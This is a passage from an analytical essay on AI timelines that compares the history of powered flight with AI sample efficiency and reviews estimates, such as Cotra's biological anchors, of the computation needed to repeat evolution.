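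Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade. This seems about right, though the engine alone didn't set the date. Engines limited how early flight could happen, but Maxim had enough power in 1894. It took another nine years for anyone to make a controlled flight, because that also required progress on control and aerodynamics.

Kokotajlo himself made a mistake about control. He wrote that with engines 100 times as powerful, people could fly something as simple as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. But a low centre of gravity doesn't keep such a craft upright, because the thrust tilts with it and nothing turns it back. A small drone with rotors stays level only because sensors and software keep correcting it, which more engine power could not do. In a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo still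 endorsed the argument and was pleased with how well his guess about engines had turned out. His main regret was this example, which contradicted the point it was meant to illustrate.

### How efficient birds and aircraft are

The Wright Flyer also used energy very inefficiently. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared animals and aircraft in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). It measured how far each could move a kilogram of its own weight on one joule, and how far each could travel on a kilojoule regardless of weight. In 2022 it added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, to the comparison.

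| Animal or aircraft | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

On the middle estimates for the first measure, the albatross is about 50 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer. A bird as inefficient as the Flyer would probably starve, but the Flyer only had to carry enough petrol. The later 747 is about 15 times as efficient as the Flyer.

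AI Impacts now says that engineers beat evolution on the first measure, since the Zephyr scores far above the albatross. That conclusion doesn't hold up, because the score leaves out the energy the drone gets from the sun. In level flight, the formula for power given earlier implies that

mass × distance / energy = ηR / g,

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and η is now the share of the fuel's or food's energy that becomes useful thrust. The Zephyr's score would require ηR to be about 1,100, but even the best gliders have a lift-to-drag ratio of only about 70.

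The wind also helps the albatross. The bird's lift-to-drag ratio is around 20, and muscle turns at most about a quarter of the energy in food into work, so with flapping alone the product of the two, ηR, would be at most about 5. The measured score implies a value between 14 and 29, compared with between 4 and 8 for the 747. Without the wind, the albatross and the airliner would be about equally efficient. Counting only the food a bird uses leaves out this outside help, and counting only the words a child hears has the same problem.

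On the second measure, by contrast, the butterfly travels between 3,000 and 20,000 times as far per kilojoule as the best machine in the 2020 comparison, mostly because it weighs about half a gram and carries no passengers. AI Impacts treats all these figures as weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, since it compared only a few cases and neither animals nor aircraft are optimized only for its two measures.

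### The two tests applied to sample efficiency

Kokotajlo uses sample efficiency as his worked example. The bad version of the objection is that people learn from much less data than AI systems do, and anyone who learned as slowly as a network would be severely disabled, so transformative AI must be far away. He replies that planes work even though a bird as wasteful as a plane would be disabled too.

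He then constructs a better version that addresses both tests, inspired by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. To be transformative, an AI system would have to do jobs like running companies, leading armies and designing chips. Unlike call-centre work, these don't generate huge amounts of data. By the time a slow learner had enough experience, its skills would be out of date, or it would have made many serious mistakes.

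The second half of the argument is that engineers won't find human-level sample efficiency for decades. They have already tried for decades. Larger networks need less data, but the trend suggests that even networks a few orders of magnitude larger than today's would still need more than people do. A computer search for a better design would probably need many generations of large populations, as evolution did. Researchers also can't blame the small size of their networks, because there is no obvious reason why a learner has to be as big as a human brain to be sample-efficient.

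Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it. He had made up its claims to be persuasive, without checking them, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need the energy efficiency or control of a bird. Aircraft turned out not to need that efficiency, and engineers soon achieved enough control.

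Later evidence supports Kokotajlo on part of the first test. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games show that a model can learn quickly on the job even if its earlier training was not sample-efficient. Training that needs a lot of data may still be worth paying for, because a company can spread the cost over many copies of the model.

This helps less with skills that a model must keep and for which hardly any data exist. Nobody can collect millions of examples of a chief executive leading a particular company through a merger. Patel's objection about lasting skills is a reason to think that sample efficiency may be necessary for some of the most valuable work. It is unclear whether in-context learning can replace it in such work.

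On the second test, EfficientZero's success on Atari games later in 2021 made the claim that decades of effort had failed look weaker. The claim about size has held up better, because under the fitted scaling law a larger model can save only a limited amount of data. So researchers probably do need new ideas, but they found some quickly, at least for simple games. Whether the claim about automated search holds depends on how much of evolution's work the search would have to repeat.

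### Is flight a fair precedent?

Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence because it is a single case, and he would like someone to study other machines that do what living things do. One encouraging example is the solar panel. A typical panel turns about 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store around 1 per cent of it, although a panel can't grow or repair itself.

Readers of the essay suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample. Physicists have produced temperatures far above those in the Sun's core, but nobody has a working fusion power station. Kokotajlo first replied that fusion also depends on controlling the hot gas, and that higher temperatures probably don't make this easier in the way that stronger engines made aircraft easier to control. Another reader disagreed, saying that fusion still mostly needs better values of basic physical variables such as pressure.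 In that reader's view, the Sun was the wrong target, because its core produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, which is less than a human body produces in the same volume, and makes up for this with its enormous size.

If that is right, fusion is consistent with the idea that one or two variables matter most, but it shows that matching nature on them may not be enough. That is a problem for any forecast based on brain size and the length of childhood. The same reader thought microscopic robots that copy themselves, as cells do, were a better counterexample. Even with a printer that could place every atom exactly, we would still need a design for the robots.

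Another objection is that flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once. That could mean flight is much easier to achieve. Kokotajlo replied that intelligence is a bundle of abilities and that most of them, including learning from little data, have probably evolved repeatedly. Dolphins can learn new games from human trainers in minutes.

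However, a trait shared by many animals may have evolved only once, in a common ancestor. Comparing brains provides better evidence. In 2025 Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues reported that birds and mammals build similar circuits for processing what they sense, but at different times and places in the embryo and from different cells. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately. *Birds and mammals independently evolved intelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that both groups put a lot of effort into raising their young. Long parental care gives a young animal time to learn safely, which may be part of why learning became so useful to them.

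These findings make sample-efficient learning look less like a rare accident. They are weaker evidence about abstract reasoning. Even an ability that evolved many times may also have taken an enormous amount of trial and error each time.

The analogy is weakest in its choice of key variables. Engineers in 1900 could use a formula to estimate how much power a given aircraft needed. AI researchers have scaling laws, but these predict how well a model will guess the next token, not whether it can run a company or learn a trade from a few examples. Kokotajlo admits that his essay doesn't argue for treating size and training time as the key variables.

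He also deliberately left both terms vague. In 2021 he thought developers had more or less reached his milestone. By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, Meta passed it with its largest Llama 3.1 model, but by Patel's figures frontier models are still much smaller than a brain. The milestone can't provide a date because these estimates disagree about whether it has been reached.

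### Useful without being birds

The blogger Alexey Guzey satirized people who dismiss AI because it can't do everything that people do. His narrator refuses to be impressed by aircraft because no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can. Wilbur Wright took a more sensible view in 1899, before he built his first glider, when he told the Smithsonian that people might never equal birds but that simple flight, at least, was possible (*letters from wilbur wright*).

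More than a century after the first powered flight, planes still don't reproduce, feed themselves or land on branches, though this matters little to airlines. The analogy would likewise still hold if neural networks never became as sample-efficient as humans, so it gives little reassurance to anyone who wants AI to learn as people do.

Karpathy (2025) applies the comparison to language models in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He describes them as ghosts rather than animals, since they come from imitating human text and not from evolution, and suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. He thinks further training might make them more like animals, but that they could also become even less like them and still be extremely useful.

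Flight shows clearly that a trait can be vital to an animal but unnecessary for a machine doing a similar job. Anyone who says that AI must have human sample efficiency therefore has to name the work that requires it and explain why more data, copying or learning in context would not be enough. If the goal is for AI to match people on the same data, the history of flight gives no reason to think that a method that needs few resources exists, and no basis for predicting when researchers might find one. The Wrights could at least see from the buzzards what they were trying to achieve, and could calculate how far short their engine fell.

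## What it would cost to repeat evolution

If engineers never work out how the brain learns from so little data, they could in principle repeat its evolution by simulating a large population of animals until something as capable as a person appeared. Researchers have estimated how much computation this would take, mostly to forecast when transformative AI might arrive.

### Counting nervous systems

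Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate while working for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimates the total number of operations (single additions or multiplications) by multiplying three numbers: the animals alive at a typical moment, the operations each nervous system performs per second, and the seconds since neurons first appeared.

Most animals are tiny, so Cotra takes a nematode worm as typical. About 10^21 nematodes may be alive at any time, and she assumes that each one's nervous system performs 10,000 operations a second. Neurons probably appeared around 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. The total is then

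10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations.

Leaving out large brains makes little difference to the estimate. Seven billion people at 10^15 operations a second come to 7 × 10^24, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and there were no people for nearly all of that time. Cotra says she has not investigated these inputs very thoroughly, and her estimate spans several powers of ten.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had earlier counted neurons instead. They allowed for 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10^10 operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulation must be. Over a billion years, the total is between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations. Shulman and Bostrom give their result as the speed a computer would need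 to simulate those billion years in one year, which they put at 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. The bottom of that range seems to be about a thousand times too low for their own inputs. Cotra's figure is close to the corrected low end, which assumes that a very simple model of a neuron is enough.

### Skipping part of evolution

Cotra also made lower estimates, which assume that engineers can avoid repeating some or all of evolution. Her lifetime estimate assumes that they will find a learning method comparable to the brain's. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. She raises this about a thousandfold, to a median of 10^27, partly because models already needed far more data than a person and partly because babies may start with useful priors. She raises it again to about 10^28, because companies could already have afforded the lowest amounts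 of computation in her range and nobody had built such a system.

Her genome estimate assumes that engineers still have to search for a good learner, but can do so among compact descriptions of brains, as evolution did. The model has one parameter for each of the genome's 750 million bytes and runs at 10^16 operations a second, ten times her figure for the brain. Each trial lasts between 1 and 32 years of simulated time, because it may take about a generation to tell which of two animals learns better. Her median estimate is 3 × 10^33 operations, enough for roughly 2 billion trials of five years each. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design such a model, since each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations per step. The artificial genomes described earlier reused their parameters in a similar way, but only to generate small networks.

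For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. This is one of the largest published estimates for any model, though newer models may have used more.

| Estimate | Operations | Powers of ten above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^24 | −2.7 |
| Lifetime, with Cotra's thousandfold allowance | 10^27 | 0.3 |
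| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6.8 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 14.3 |

According to Epoch AI figures cited in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computation used for the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, developers would reach 10^41 operations in about 26 years. But the best AI chips perform roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so a run of that size would take 10^29 joules today, over 100 million times the energy the world uses in a year. Repeating evolution would therefore require far more efficient hardware, a search that needs much less computation, or both.

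### What the count leaves out

Repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating animals' bodies and surroundings, which evolution did not have to compute. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the estimate covers only nervous systems and omits the computation needed to simulate their environment. Using as much computation for the environment as for the nervous systems would only double the total, but it would leave just 10,000 operations a second to simulate each worm's surroundings. At 10^11 operations a second for each worm, about what a modest graphics chip can do, the total would rise to 10^48 operations.

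Cotra expects simulating environments to take much less computation than simulating the animals in them. That seems plausible if simple environments are enough, as they are for programs that learn board games. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning might even work better than a copy of nature. Nobody knows how simple such a world could be and still produce general intelligence. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only in real time, so important steps might take millions of years.

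Cotra's count also omits whatever cells did before neurons evolved, and the chemistry by which genes build a body. She thinks engineers could improve on evolution in other ways, but she keeps the estimate at 10^41 partly to make up for these omissions.

### How much evolution wasted

Much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and it can act against intelligence because a large brain has drawbacks. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could instead test for intelligence directly, discard failures early and make the tests gradually harder.

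Shulman and Bostrom say that such improvements might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these numbers. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring even the largest total, 3 × 10^51, below the computation xAI used for Grok 4, while a reduction of 5 would leave it at 3 × 10^46. They doubt the reduction would be large enough to make the project feasible.

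Cotra's count includes worms, but only a small fraction of the animals alive at any time belonged to the line that led to humans. If that line made up a millionth of the total, its nervous systems performed about 10^35 operations. This lower figure is right only if the human line was likely to succeed. If it succeeded mostly by luck, the other lines were failed attempts, and repeating the process would require their computation too.

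In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope emphasizes another kind of waste, the learning lost when each individual dies. If a human brain changes twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes only once. Pope calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes even if it saved only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns.

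He uses this to argue that human history is no guide to whether AI systems will suddenly become much more capable. People advanced quickly once they could keep what earlier generations had learned, but AI developers already keep the result of every training step. Evolution in effect trained billions of learners briefly and deleted each one, whereas developers put most of their computation into one long run.

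This is a good reason to expect that training can take much less computation than evolution, but it explains only part of the 10^41. Most of that total comes from worms, which don't learn much. Also, keeping what a network has learned preserves its knowledge and skills but doesn't necessarily make it learn faster. Selection could improve the learning method itself, even though it discarded each animal's knowledge.

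### Why our existence proves little

All these estimates assume that a second run of evolution would produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't make this a safe assumption. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. We therefore can't infer from our own existence which is true, provided the universe is big enough for intelligence to have appeared somewhere even in the second case. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

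Whether the argument works depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules using an imaginary coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms without knowing its number.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone in the rooms. Waking up is not evidence about the coin, because everyone who exists wakes up, so heads and tails remain equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails.

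The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. You therefore start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

Applied to evolution, SSA supports the selection effect if the group consists of evolved intelligent beings, because all of them find that evolution succeeded. SIA comes close to the opposite conclusion. If intelligence evolves easily rather than with difficulty, there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. SIA therefore multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about that factor, which almost no evidence from biology could outweigh.

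That is also the main reason to distrust SIA. Under SIA, anyone who gives any chance at all to an infinite universe full of people like us must be certain that we live in one. Defenders accept such results. For anyone who doesn't, the computation needed to repeat evolution has no known upper limit. If one Earth in a million produces intelligence, reliably repeating the process would take about a million Earths, which raises the estimate from 10^41 to 10^47.

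The timing of evolution provides some evidence that doesn't depend on SIA. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests intelligence rarely evolves. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have expected to appear earlier, and it would be a coincidence if its typical timescale matched the lifetime of a star.

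Timing also limits how many very unlikely steps there can have been. The chance of completing n such steps, one after another, grows in proportion to the time available raised to the power n. Among planets that succeed within 5.6 billion years, the share that succeed within the first 4.5 billion is therefore

(4.5 / 5.6)^n.

For seven steps this probability is about a fifth, so our early arrival would be only mildly surprising. For a hundred steps it is about one in 3 billion. There were probably only a few such steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the formula limits only the number of steps, so a single step could still be almost impossibly unlikely.

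### What crows and octopuses add

The selection effect hides the difficulty of an evolutionary step only if it led to us. It gives no reason to expect clever animals on other branches, so abilities that also evolved there were probably not very hard to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to.

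This is good evidence against a nearly impossible step between the first simple brains and those of crows. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human intelligence may evolve easily, it may require a very unlikely step beyond the level of crows, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually adaptable kind of brain. Eyes show how the last possibility could work. They evolved many times, but all use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a shared ancestor.

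The first species to reach the human level may prevent others from following, as people perhaps did when other human species died out. The fact that no other species has reached it may therefore be only weak evidence that it is hard to reach.

The evidence from other animals is more encouraging for sample efficiency than for human intelligence as a whole. Betty the crow solved a new problem without long training, and birds seem to have evolved some of their brain circuits separately from mammals. Learning quickly from experience was therefore probably not an extremely unlikely step, even if some other step after the first brains was.

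### Shortcuts open to engineers

Engineers can study the result of evolution without repeating it. In 2024, researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons, and a wiring map doesn't show how the connections change during learning. But if the inherited part of the brain's design consists mainly of learning rules and training signals, as Byrnes and Marblestone suggest, neuroscientists could give engineers the most useful part without mapping every synapse.

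Developers already take a shortcut by training models on human records. Text contains much of what people have learned and passed on over thousands of years, so a model trained on it doesn't have to rediscover arithmetic or farming. Cotra expected that a model would also need its own efficient way of learning, and that researchers would have to train it over many long trials because hand-written methods were improving too slowly. She estimated that training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, in hour-long practice sessions, would take about 2 × 10^25 operations.

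Meta exceeded that amount when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, and GPT-6 Astra has since come close to people's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3's games. Much of Astra's ability to learn in context presumably came from predicting human text, so at least this kind of fast learning didn't require anything like evolution's trials, which each take a generation. Learning lasting skills is a harder test of whether training on the human record can replace repeating evolution, because that record contains what people learned but not how their brains learn.

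Engineers can also search for learning rules directly. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a population of game-playing agents improve the learning rule they shared. The resulting rule did better on Atari games than the best rules people had designed, and it also worked on games it had not been tuned for. The search took far less computation than training a large language model. It is the closest of these methods to repeating evolution, but it adjusted the rule by following gradients instead of relying on random mutations. The agents still practised for much longer than a person would, so the new rule did not match the brain's sample efficiency.

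### Yudkowsky's criticism and a reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that estimates like Cotra's can't predict when powerful AI will arrive, because he expects new methods to make the calculations irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, his own rough comparison puts the right figure for training somewhere between those for evolution and a human childhood. He expects new methods to move AI away from finding good designs by blind chance, as evolution does, and towards getting as much as possible out of each experience, as a child does.

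That fits the shortcuts above, but it is hardly a prediction, because Cotra's estimates for evolution and a human lifetime differ by 17 orders of magnitude. In its 2026 review, Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect powerful AI sooner than Cotra's forecast of the 2050s, but that the shift to new methods that he predicted has not happened. Cotra's largest mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about threefold. Dropping the evolution estimate and the other extreme figures barely changes her forecast.

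Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors method. But in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the method is useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive, even if it can't give a date. On this view, the amount of computation evolution used is a generous upper limit on the amount needed to build AI, because engineers should be able to do at least as well as a process without foresight.

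This answers the complaint that nobody would build AI so wastefully, but it doesn't address the selection effect or the computation needed to simulate a world. Cotra gave about a 10 per cent chance that even her evolution estimate was too low for the methods of 2020. The limit holds only if evolution would usually succeed again on a planet like ours, and if a simulated world that takes little computation could replace the real one.
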